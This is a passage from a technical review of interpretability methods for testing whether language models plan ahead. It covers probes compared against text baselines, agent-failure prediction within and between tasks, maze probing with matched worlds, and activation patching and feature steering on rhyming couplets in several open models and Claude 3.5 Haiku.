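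The text could still explain most of the probe's accuracy. Two problems of 300 tokens can differ greatly in difficulty, and the wording will often show which is harder. For example, one might require a sorted list, while the other involves a graph with awkward constraints. A probe that had learned to recognise hard problems would keep nearly all its accuracy after the subtraction. Di Cicco also capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so some attempts may have failed only because the program didn't fit, and a problem's wording can suggest how long a program it needs.

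A predictor that reads the problem would be a much stronger baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Ge et al. for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.786 from the problem statement alone, and 0.841 when it also used other fixed properties of the task. The benchmark and systems differ from Di Cicco's, so we can't subtract these figures from 0.881, but they suggest that a baseline using the text could score far above 0.657.

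### Word counts and text embeddings

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the best of four text baselines. The first used word counts, weighted towards rarer words, and the second used numerical features of the question. The third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added a label for its expected difficulty. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147, and gave the other 402 wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations.

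In predicting whether the answer would be correct, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, and its scores varied by more than that between test splits. In predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, the margin was 7.4 points, about four times the variation between splits. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly all such questions name a year, so a probe could have used the year as a cue. On these questions alone, the margin rose to 9.6 points.

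Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model does, so its activations must encode it by the time it writes the refusal, whereas correctness depends on facts about the world that the model needn't represent. The pattern varies across models. The refusal margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. On PopQA, another factual question set, Llama's probe for correctness beat the text baseline by 24.9 points and Qwen's by 4.4. Kazei also warns that a margin of a point or two can arise by chance, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four.

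The refusal result is good evidence of internal information, but that information may concern only the next token. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe seems to detect that the model is about to write "As", which any model must represent just before writing it. Such a representation would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan, which requires a representation that acts more than one token ahead.

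Word counts also miss what a sentence means. A text embedding captures more of the meaning by using a separate neural network to summarise the passage as a vector. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline for probes that classify whether a user's request requires outside information, some calculation, or a change to an external system, such as making a booking. These three yes-or-no labels make eight classes. On 920 test requests, the probes for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 to 86.0 per cent for baselines using word counts, letter sequences and the embedding.

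Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the request already contains the answer. The probes' scores fell to between 58.2 and 62.3 per cent and the baselines' to between 35.9 and 38.6 per cent, so the probes rely less on surface wording than the baselines do.

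But the labels in this experiment describe the request, so a careful reader could assign them from the text alone, and they would be the same whatever the model did next. The probes beat the embedding because the language models represent the requests better, and the experiment can't show whether any model intends to use a tool. Choo and colleagues say they did not test whether the models use this information. Because a large model's activations summarize the prompt unusually well, a probe can beat several text baselines without detecting a plan.

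A stricter baseline would give the same prompts to a different language model and train a probe on that model to predict the first model's behaviour. If this probe did equally well, the information would not be specific to the first model. But two models with similar training might form the same plan, so equal performance would not rule out a plan.

### Predicting whole responses from the prompt

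These problems bear on one of the broadest claims about planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from the end of the prompt to predict six attributes of the response. Their main tests used four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models, which had no chat training. They chose attributes that the first token of the response can't determine, which guards against the problem with Kazei's refusals.

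The last column of the table lists cues that a text-only predictor might use. These are candidates rather than measured effects.

| Attribute of the response | Source of the prompts | Possible cues in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Breadth of the question, any format it requests |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of quantities, type of problem |
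| Which animal enters a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | Setting and characters in the opening sentence |
| Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | The question itself, for a predictor able to answer it |
| Whether the answer is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Subject and difficulty |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | CREAK, FEVER | How familiar the claim is |

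For length and reasoning steps, Dong and colleagues report correlations between predicted and actual values that were strong in the chat models and weaker in the base models. For the other attributes, they compare the probes with random guessing. Beating random guessing rules out very little. A request to explain why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will usually get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a predictor could learn this from the prompts alone, without access to the model's activations.

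Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their own response lengths. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and those of most chat models were only slightly better. The models are therefore poor at stating a token count in advance, but this result doesn't show how well a predictor trained on the prompts would do, because the probes were trained on thousands of known lengths and the models had at most a few examples.

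The test across datasets is more informative. Probes trained on one dataset still did better than chance on another, for example from GSM8K to MATH, so they had learned more than the quirks of a single source. However, problems with more quantities tend to need more steps in both datasets, so a probe that relies on this cue can transfer too.

In two of the tasks, probe accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues propose that the model first plans an outline of the response and then concentrates on local wording. But they reused probes from the earlier experiments at each of these points, and an activation in the middle of a sentence may hold the same information in a form that those probes weren't trained to detect. We'd also expect accuracy to rise near the end if the text written so far increasingly revealed the attribute,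 as they acknowledge.

The experiments show that activations at the end of a prompt contain information about the coming response. Without a strong text-only baseline, we can't tell how much of that information the model computed for its response and how much describes the prompt. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations influence the response.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

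All the baselines so far compare different prompts. A stricter approach is to run one prompt many times with random sampling, so that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The prompt is the same in every run, so it can't predict the outcome. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the activations before the first sampled token are also the same, so a probe at that point must score 0.5, which is chance. If a later probe can tell successful runs from failed ones, it must be detecting something that happened after sampling began.

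Dong and colleagues always chose the model's most probable next token, so each prompt had one fixed response. They suggest instead averaging an attribute over several sampled responses, for example ten. A probe could then predict the model's tendency on a prompt, but it still couldn't predict the result of an individual run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI agents, language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Other researchers had reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for predicting whether an agent would fail. Two tasks from the Django software project show how such scores can arise. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

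There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run belongs to the harder task and the successful run to the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the order is reversed. The other 18 pairs compare runs of the same task, which have equal scores and count as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish any two runs of the same task. In general,

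AUROC<sub>pooled</sub> = *w* · AUROC<sub>within</sub> + (1 − *w*) · AUROC<sub>between</sub>

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model. It is 0.18 in the example, but below 0.0007 in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has far more pairs between tasks than within them. If a monitor went from guessing to perfection within every task, the pooled score would rise by less than 0.0004. In these datasets, a predictor that knew only how difficult each task was reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, and exactly 0.500 within tasks.

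Early in a run, existing monitors had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes on activations were also weak. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. Under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

Di Cicco used one attempt per task, so the 0.881 comes entirely from comparisons between tasks and may reflect only their difficulty. That would still help in deciding which tasks to give the model, but it wouldn't show what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A probe's poor scores within tasks aren't evidence against plans, because a run can fail through an accident that was unpredictable from its early steps. Once the runs diverge, the text of each run also becomes a cue, so a probe needs a new baseline that reads the text up to the same point.

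### Looking for a path the model did not choose

Sion's maze study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, included text baselines in its original design. Each prompt describes a small maze with two opening moves, A and B. Each move leads down a separate branch of states to a reward, and the model must answer with the letter of the better move. The experiment tests whether, when the model answers A, its activations also contain the states that would have followed B.

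A failed probe would mean little if the model couldn't do the task, so Sion first tested several models. Three chose the better move only 55 to 61 per cent of the time in short mazes. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it got 60 out of 60 right in an independent check and 48 out of 60 in the longer mazes used for the main test.

The probe had to pick the second state on the unchosen branch from six candidates. The mazes came in pairs that differed on that branch but had the same best move, and the probe got credit only if it was right on both. Guessing independently on each maze would succeed 1/36 of the time, or about 0.028. Before opening the test data, Sion fixed the probe and required it to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95 per cent confidence interval lay above zero.

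| Predictor | Share of pairs right in both mazes |
|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | 0.020 |
| Average of the prompt's token embeddings | 0.000 |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 |
| Seven text features plus the model's choice of A or B | 0.195 |
| Identify the other states first, then guess between the two left over | about 0.020 |

On 293 pairs, the probe beat only the baseline that averaged the embeddings, so the test failed. The baseline that used text features and the model's choice did nearly ten times as well as the probe, without tracing any path through the maze. If the probe had scored 0.15, comparing it with guessing would have made the result look like a discovery, even though simple features of the text did better.

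Sion then investigated the failure on the development data. Simple linear probes could decode the model's choice from its activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, but the main probe couldn't reliably identify even the first state on the chosen branch, which is written in the prompt. The main probe had to match Gemma's activation to the candidates' names, which were arbitrary labels, and it represented each name by fixed embeddings that didn't depend on context. When Sion replaced these with Gemma's activations at each name's position in the prompt, the new probe identified the target in both mazes for 69 per cent of pairs.

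The probe's success had a simpler explanation. Each maze had only two states at the second level, one on each branch, so anything that identifies the chosen state also identifies the unchosen one. A control that predicted the chosen state and then picked the other scored 0.818, higher than the probe's 0.688. Sion had already prepared a second confirmatory study but suspended it because more mazes of the same kind could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

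### Matched worlds

Sion's evidence matrix helps researchers avoid such mistakes. For each of Sion's tests of content, computation and guidance, it lists the explanations the test can exclude and the strongest claim it permits. Beating a simpler predictor, for instance, rules out only that predictor. Sion recommends recording in advance which inputs stay the same, which predictors this excludes and what score to expect by chance.

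The new mazes, which Sion calls matched worlds, have two continuations on the unchosen branch. In one world, continuation B leads to a reward and C to a dead end; in its partner, they swap roles. The model's choice and the candidates' names stay the same. Sion placed the changed lines after the names, so Gemma's activations at the names were bit-for-bit identical in both worlds.

A shortcut that uses a fixed rule based only on the model's choice, the candidates and the activations at their names can't exceed 0.5 accuracy over the pair of worlds. These inputs are the same in both worlds, so the rule gives the same answer in both, but the correct answer is B in one and C in the other. Random guessing doesn't help, because the guesses contain no information about which world is which. To do better, a probe needs information from the activation just before the answer, where the model has processed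 the changed lines.

The limit doesn't apply to every text baseline, because the full prompts still differ and a program that traced the rules could solve both worlds. A probe that scores above 0.5 might therefore have detected some other effect of the changed lines, such as a calculation backwards from the reward.

Sion also had to correct the score expected by chance. The original plan counted the pairs in which both answers were right and assumed that guessing would succeed in a quarter of them. That is true only if the two guesses are independent:

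| How an uninformed probe guesses | Both answers right | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each world | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always the same answer in both | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always opposite answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe that detects a difference between the prompts, but not what the difference means, could give them opposite answers. It would then get both right half the time. In simulations of this case, the original test always gave a false positive. Sion switched to accuracy per world, which stays at 0.50 in all three cases. To judge significance, the new test averages the results within each family of related mazes, then randomly reverses the signs of the families' deviations from 0.50 and counts how often the outcome is at least as good. Its false-positive rate in the simulations was 2.2 to 2.5 per cent, in line with the intended 2.5.

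### Why a failed probe does not show absence

In the first run with matched worlds, the probe scored 0.479 on the unchosen continuation. Sion classed this result as inconclusive, rather than as evidence that Gemma doesn't represent the continuation, because the probe failed a positive control, a test where the answer is known. The control was to pick out the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. The probe scored 0.399, and the passing score was 0.80.

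The control improved with a different layer and more training data. At layer 40, its score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training mazes to 0.752 with 852, and reached 0.886 on new families after a further extension. The activations already contained the information, but the earlier probes had failed to extract most of it. The final probe also identified which continuation of the chosen branch led to the reward, with 0.756 accuracy.

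On the unchosen branch, the same probe scored 0.521 (95 per cent interval 0.480 to 0.557, *p* = 0.18, 141 families). This result is more informative than the first failure because the probe had passed its controls. It suggests that a strong signal detectable by this probe is unlikely at the one position tested, in mazes that Gemma solved correctly. Gemma could still hold the unchosen path at another position or in a form that the probe can't detect. The controls concerned the chosen branch, so they don't guarantee that the probe can detect the unchosen one.

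When Sion put the changed lines before the candidates' names, accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. The activations at the names could then differ between the two worlds, so the 0.5 limit no longer applied. A decoder given only those activations scored 0.445, which suggests that the activation before the answer added information when combined with them. This comparison was post hoc, and Sion presents the interpretation as a hypothesis.

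The figures 0.756 and 0.521 come from different conditions, so they don't show that Gemma represents the path it takes more clearly than the one it rejects. In the closest comparison, with identical activations at the names, the probe scored 0.712 on the chosen branch, but only 26 families qualified and Sion selected them afterwards. Sion considered a fresh test of the unchosen branch with about 600 families but didn't run it. Sion estimated that the test would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over guessing.

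## Swapping activations between two prompts

A probe only reads activations, so even a perfect score can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Activation patching can test this because it changes an activation while the model runs. Ma and Rui used both methods on rhyming couplets in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

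### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui first checked how far ahead a probe can predict ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, let the models continue them, and trained probes to predict the token *k* places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than a predictor based only on how common each token was.

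In the couplets, the last word of the second line came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet the probe at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes did at that distance. In ordinary text, a probe does better the closer it is to its target, but in the couplets, probes at the rhyme word ("fright") and at the line break clearly beat probes at the first words of the second line, which are closer to the ending. Ma and Rui take this as evidence that the model processes the two positions in a special way.

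The line break's advantage in accuracy over the first word of the second line grew with model size. At the best layer, it rose from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence interval for the advantage included zero, but the largest model in each family showed a clear advantage.

The general-text control rules out the possibility that activations reveal words eight tokens ahead in any kind of text. But it provides little evidence about the cue's effect, because most passages in The Pile contain no word that restricts the token eight places later the way "fright" restricts the end of the couplet by its sound. A better control for the cue would be prose in which a line happens to end in "fright". If a probe could decode the "-ight" sound equally well at that line break, the model would be carrying the sound forward whether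 or not it had a rhyme to write.

### Making the swap

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a general recipe for patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Applied to the couplets, it has five steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, here "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear".
2. Run the model on the "fear" prompt, called the donor, and save its activation *h*′ at layer *ℓ* and position *i*.
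3. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, called the recipient. When the computation reaches layer *ℓ*, replace the activation *h* at position *i* with *h*′, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Sample a number of second lines and count how many end in a word that rhymes with "fear".
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. The experiment can't detect how the model handles anything that is the same in both prompts. Ma and Rui's five pairs were fright and fear, doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each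 pair are close in meaning but don't rhyme, so a new rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of topic.

The location of the swap matters just as much. Swapping early-layer activations at "fright" changes little more than the cue, so a new rhyme shows only that the model rhymes with the word it was given. After a swap at the line break, "fright" is still in the prompt and every later position can attend to it. The model can rhyme with "fear" only if the line break carried information about the rhyme and that information outweighed the word in the prompt.

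Swapping activations at the rhyme word is more informative in later layers. If the swap still changes the model's rhyme there, later positions are still getting the sound from "fright" at that depth. If it no longer does, information about the sound has already moved to another position.

Ma and Rui's prompts also supplied the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". This makes the test harder to pass, because the effect of a patch at the line break has to last through three fixed words before it can change anything. It also means the experiment can't show whether the rhyme would have influenced those words.

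### One model out of fourteen

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but much less well from around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where 63 per cent of second lines took the donor's rhyme (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). Ma and Rui call this a handoff because the position that controls the rhyme changes partway through the network. There was no handoff in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the rhyme word remained effective across the layers and patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer.

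The 63 per cent figure is the highest result from many layers, and picking the highest result tends to exaggerate an effect. Ma and Rui also patched every layer at once, which avoids having to pick a layer. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the donor's rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 (3–14) |
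| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 (57–75) |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 (1–7) |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 (1–7) |

Changing the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in a large share of lines in every model family, for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. These models respond to the cue and the patching method can detect it, so a general failure of the method can't explain the low figures at the line break. Patching any of the three supplied words after the line break never produced the donor's rhyme.

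The Qwen3 rows are consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding, from a study of features in the same model family, that these models use little planning in couplets. The models with 8 billion parameters still end the couplet on at least a matching vowel in over 70 per cent of cases, so a model can rhyme fairly well without relying on the line break.

Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering. They averaged the activations over 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds, took the difference between two averages, and added 1.5 times this difference to the activations while the model completed new prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time across layers 30 to 40, and steering at the rhyme word again lost its effect near layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering worked only at the rhyme word. The multiplier of 1.5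 pushes the activation further than the natural difference between prompts, so the higher rate in Gemma-3-27B doesn't mean that patching underestimated the role of the line break. The steering experiment is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the five word pairs used for patching.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had already found much the same thing. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and saw a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since Gemma 3 12B, which is larger and newer than Gemma 2 9B, scored zero in Ma and Rui's test. Nobody has yet shown what these two models have in common that the others lack.

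### Tracing the route through five attention heads

Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head moves information between positions separately. To find which heads in Gemma-3-27B carry the rhyme from "fright" to the line break, Ma and Rui replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45. No single replacement had a measurable effect.

They then ranked the heads by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word. For three heads, in layers 28 and 30, this weight was between 0.95 and 0.99. Replacing the top one, two or three heads still did almost nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46 per cent of the lines.

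The first three heads may still contribute something despite this jump. Ma and Rui counted finished rhymes, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can hide partial contributions. The model gives each token a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and raising a token's score by 2 can add 1 percentage point to its probability or 40, depending on its starting probability. A single head might raise the score of "appear" without making it likely enough to be sampled. Comparing the scores of "appear" and "night" directly would show this. The heads may also duplicate each other, in which case the untouched ones would keep supplying the sound of "fright".

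An ordinary patch can't tell how the information reached a head. Path patching can, because it changes only what travels along a chosen route through the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalised the technique in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Ma and Rui used a two-stage version to isolate the route from the rhyme word, through the selected heads, to the line break and then to the output:

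1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at the rhyme word replaced by the one from the "fear" run, and saved what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the unmodified "fright" prompt and inserted the saved outputs of the selected heads at the line break.

In the second run, the activation at "fright" is unchanged. Any later position that attends directly to it still receives information about "fright", so a rhyme with "fear" must come from the information the heads moved to the line break.

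When Ma and Rui swapped only the top five heads, 57 per cent of lines ended in the donor's rhyme. Replacing the whole activation at the best layer gave 63 per cent, so the five heads achieved 90 per cent of that rate. The rate was between 44 and 57 per cent for sets of five to nine heads, 47 per cent for ten and 32 per cent for fifteen. Ma and Rui conclude that a small group of heads does nearly all the routing. They ranked the heads by attention weights instead of by the outcome, which limited the scope for picking favourable heads, but they chose to use five after seeing that five gave the highest rate. They acknowledge that the interval around the 90 per cent figure extends beyond 100.

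The 90 per cent is also easy to misread as the share of the mechanism that the five heads explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define such a share by the opposite procedure. A hypothesis names the paths that matter, and the researchers feed every other path with input from a different prompt:

proportion explained = (1 − *D*<sub>others</sub> / *D*<sub>all</sub>) × 100%

Here *D*<sub>others</sub> is the average change in the output when only the supposedly unimportant paths receive the other prompt, and *D*<sub>all</sub> is the change when all paths do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this demanding test to a well-known account of how a two-layer model repeats phrases from earlier in its text. The three parts of the account scored 64.1, 48.7 and 53.3 per cent when tested separately, but only 28.2 per cent when tested together. Adding more paths to the account raised the combined score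 to 48.6 per cent.

Ma and Rui inserted the output of five heads and changed nothing else, which reproduced most of the effect of a full swap at the line break. This experiment doesn't measure how well Gemma-3-27B would rhyme if it had to rely on the route through those heads.

Three of the five heads attend almost exclusively to "fright", and patching the feed-forward components at the line break, which process each position separately, had no effect. The simplest explanation is that the heads copy the sound of the rhyme word to the line break and later positions use the copy. The model may not have chosen "night" at that point, though a feed-forward component could still help with such a choice even if patching it alone had no effect.

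### Checking for damage

Ma and Rui inserted two controls at the rhyme word, the zero vector and the activation from the unrelated weather sentence, to check that their patches did more than disrupt the model. On the fright and fear pair, the real patch reached 96 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B. The controls stayed near zero at every layer, with an upper confidence limit of at most 17 per cent.

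These controls show that the new rhyme came from the content of the donor's activation. But Ma and Rui report them only at the rhyme word, where it's unsurprising that a different word gives a different rhyme. Neither control covers the claim about the line break, which is the claim that needs them.

The gap is less serious than it sounds, because random damage is unlikely to produce a rhyme for "fear" at any position. A vector of zeros is also a crude control. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they prefer activations from a matched prompt, partly because these keep the model closer to its normal operation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally, and suggests that conclusions drawn from them are unreliable.

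Other results in the study help clarify the line break's role. In Gemma-3-27B, the comma between "fright" and the line break is a separate token, and patching it had almost no effect at any layer. The study also tested the smaller Gemma-3 models on the same word pairs, which they split into tokens in the same way, and patching their line breaks gave 0 or 1 per cent.

Ma and Rui also repeated the two-stage procedure with randomly chosen heads and with heads that attend to the comma. The donor's rhyme never appeared, however many heads they replaced. This confirms that the effect depends on heads that read the rhyme word. The test is weaker as a control for damage to the model, because the first stage changes only the rhyme word. A head that doesn't read that word produces almost the same output as before, so inserting its output barely disturbs the model.

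A donor with the same rhyme makes a better comparison. Replacing "fright" with "sight" would change the activation at the line break by a realistic amount, and the rhyme should stay the same. Jacopin (2026) included this control in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a study of four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, though the patching experiment used only Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were four-line poems cut off after the third line. Each donor matched its recipient except for the last word of that line, and Jacopin patched the activation at the line break after it.

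| Donor activation | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own | Nothing | No change in any of 42 runs |
| From a point in the line before the two prompts differ | Nothing | No change |
| From a line ending on the same rhyme | The rhyme stays | 114 of 420 lines kept it, against 136 without the patch (*p* = 0.11) |
| From a line ending on a different rhyme | The rhyme moves, if the line break controls it | 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, against 4 without the patch (*p* = 0.12) |

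The second row is a check on the code. Attention runs only from earlier positions to later ones, so the two activations must be identical. An earlier version of Jacopin's code failed this check, which exposed an error. The last row comes from patching every layer at once, and the experiment could have detected a redirection rate of about 1.4 per cent.

The activations at the line break did differ between donor and recipient, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. So Gemma 2 2B, like most of Ma and Rui's models, encodes the preceding word at the line break but doesn't use this information to choose the rhyme. Jacopin could not extend the test to Llama 3.2 1B because it rhymed too rarely on these poems.

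### Five pairs and a missing base rate

For each layer, Ma and Rui sampled 20 second lines from each of the five pairs, 100 in total. Lines from the same pair aren't independent, because a pair that suits the method makes all 20 of its lines more likely to succeed. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the success rate ranged from 40 per cent for one pair to 90 per cent for another. Ma and Rui therefore treat the pair as the independent unit and compute the interval by repeatedly drawing five pairs at random, with replacement. This gives an interval of 48 to 78 per cent, compared with about 53 to 72 per cent if the 100 lines were treated as independent.

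Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because five pairs can't represent the variety of English rhymes. The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models still holds, because the difference is enormous and the steering results agree with it. Smaller differences are less certain. The two-stage head patch gave a higher rate than the ordinary one, 57 per cent against 46, even though it is the more restrictive test, and with five pairs this may well be chance.

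The intervals in the table of all-layer patches treat the lines as independent. Ma and Rui write that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose interval at the line break excludes zero, but the three Qwen3 models at 7 per cent have intervals of 3 to 14 per cent, which also exclude zero. An interval of this type excludes zero as soon as one line takes the donor's rhyme. We should instead compare the rates with how often the same model would end on that rhyme without any patch, but Ma and Rui don't give this base rate.

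A base rate of several per cent is plausible for some pairs. In one prompt, a woman wanders home alone "into the dark". An unpatched model that rhymes poorly could easily end the next line on "light" or "night", which would count as a success because the donor word is "night". Seven such lines out of that pair's 20 alone would produce the 7 per cent. In one of Jacopin's experiments, Gemma 2 2B ended 21 of 720 lines (about 3 per cent) on the target rhyme before any intervention.

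The base rate may not be the whole explanation, because patching the rhyme word in Qwen3 0.6B gave only 1 per cent, and chance rhymes should have turned up there too. But the difference between one line and seven is small, particularly with five pairs, and the Qwen3 figures show no trend with size. They don't establish that small Qwen3 models plan at the line break, or that the true effect is exactly zero.

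### Does the model normally use the line break?

Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break during normal generation. The information might affect the output only when someone inserts a conflicting version.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two kinds of patching result. If inserting an activation makes the donor's behaviour appear, the activation is sufficient for that behaviour in the setting tested. If replacing it makes the recipient's behaviour disappear, it was necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if the model can get the rhyme sound from either "fright" or the line break, inserting a new sound at the line break might produce the new rhyme, but removing the old sound there would not stop the original rhyme, because "fright" would still supply it. Ma and Rui tested sufficiency, since they counted rhymes with the donor word.

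Maar and colleagues came closer to testing necessity in Gemma 3 27B. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both, and measured how often the model still rhymed. It rhymed well when only one was blocked, but badly when both were. Presumably the line break could still attend to the last word, since otherwise blocking that word would have removed the rhyme entirely.

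So the line break normally holds enough information, without anyone inserting it, for the model to rhyme when it can't look back at the word. The model doesn't need that information, though, because it can also rhyme using the word alone. Blocking attention might also have forced the model to rely on a route it seldom uses. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads of this kind, which take over a task only when researchers disable the heads that usually perform it.

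Ma and Rui's swap provides some evidence about which source the model relies on more. After the patch, the prompt still contained "fright", but the activation at the line break encoded "fear", and Gemma-3-27B rhymed with "fear" in about two thirds of the lines. The inserted activation came from an ordinary couplet, so it wasn't extreme enough to dominate the computation by size alone. The model therefore probably also relies partly on the line break in normal use. A direct test would replace the activation there with an average over many different rhymes, leave "fright" in the prompt, and measure how much less often the model rhymes.

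## Suppressing or injecting a planned word

Ma and Rui's swaps changed how a couplet ended, but couldn't show whether the coming rhyme shapes the words before it. A stronger test is to change the representation of one planned word and let the model write the whole line. If the model was planning, both the last word and the earlier words that prepare for it should change.

### "Rabbit" and "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

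Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked it to complete the couplet. Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feed-forward components with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, so researchers can trace an output word back to the features that contributed to it. An important part of the computation took place at the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written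 any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, in which features for sound and meaning combine at the last word.

The trace describes an imperfect imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself. In a separate trace for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which agrees with this result.

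They also injected features for words that did not fit the couplet. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they injected "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

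Injecting the "green" feature made the model end the line with "green", even though this broke the rhyme with "light". The injection seems to have done more than suggest a topic, which could have put "green" anywhere in the line and would have left the rhyme intact. Topic may still have some influence, because the feature also activates when the model reads "green" in ordinary text. One of the lines that followed a "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature stands partly for the animal rather than the word.

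As a control, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the intervention at each token, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break, so injecting "green" does not raise its probability regardless of where the injection is made. The control is less informative about suppression, because the model's own "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, leaving little to suppress elsewhere.

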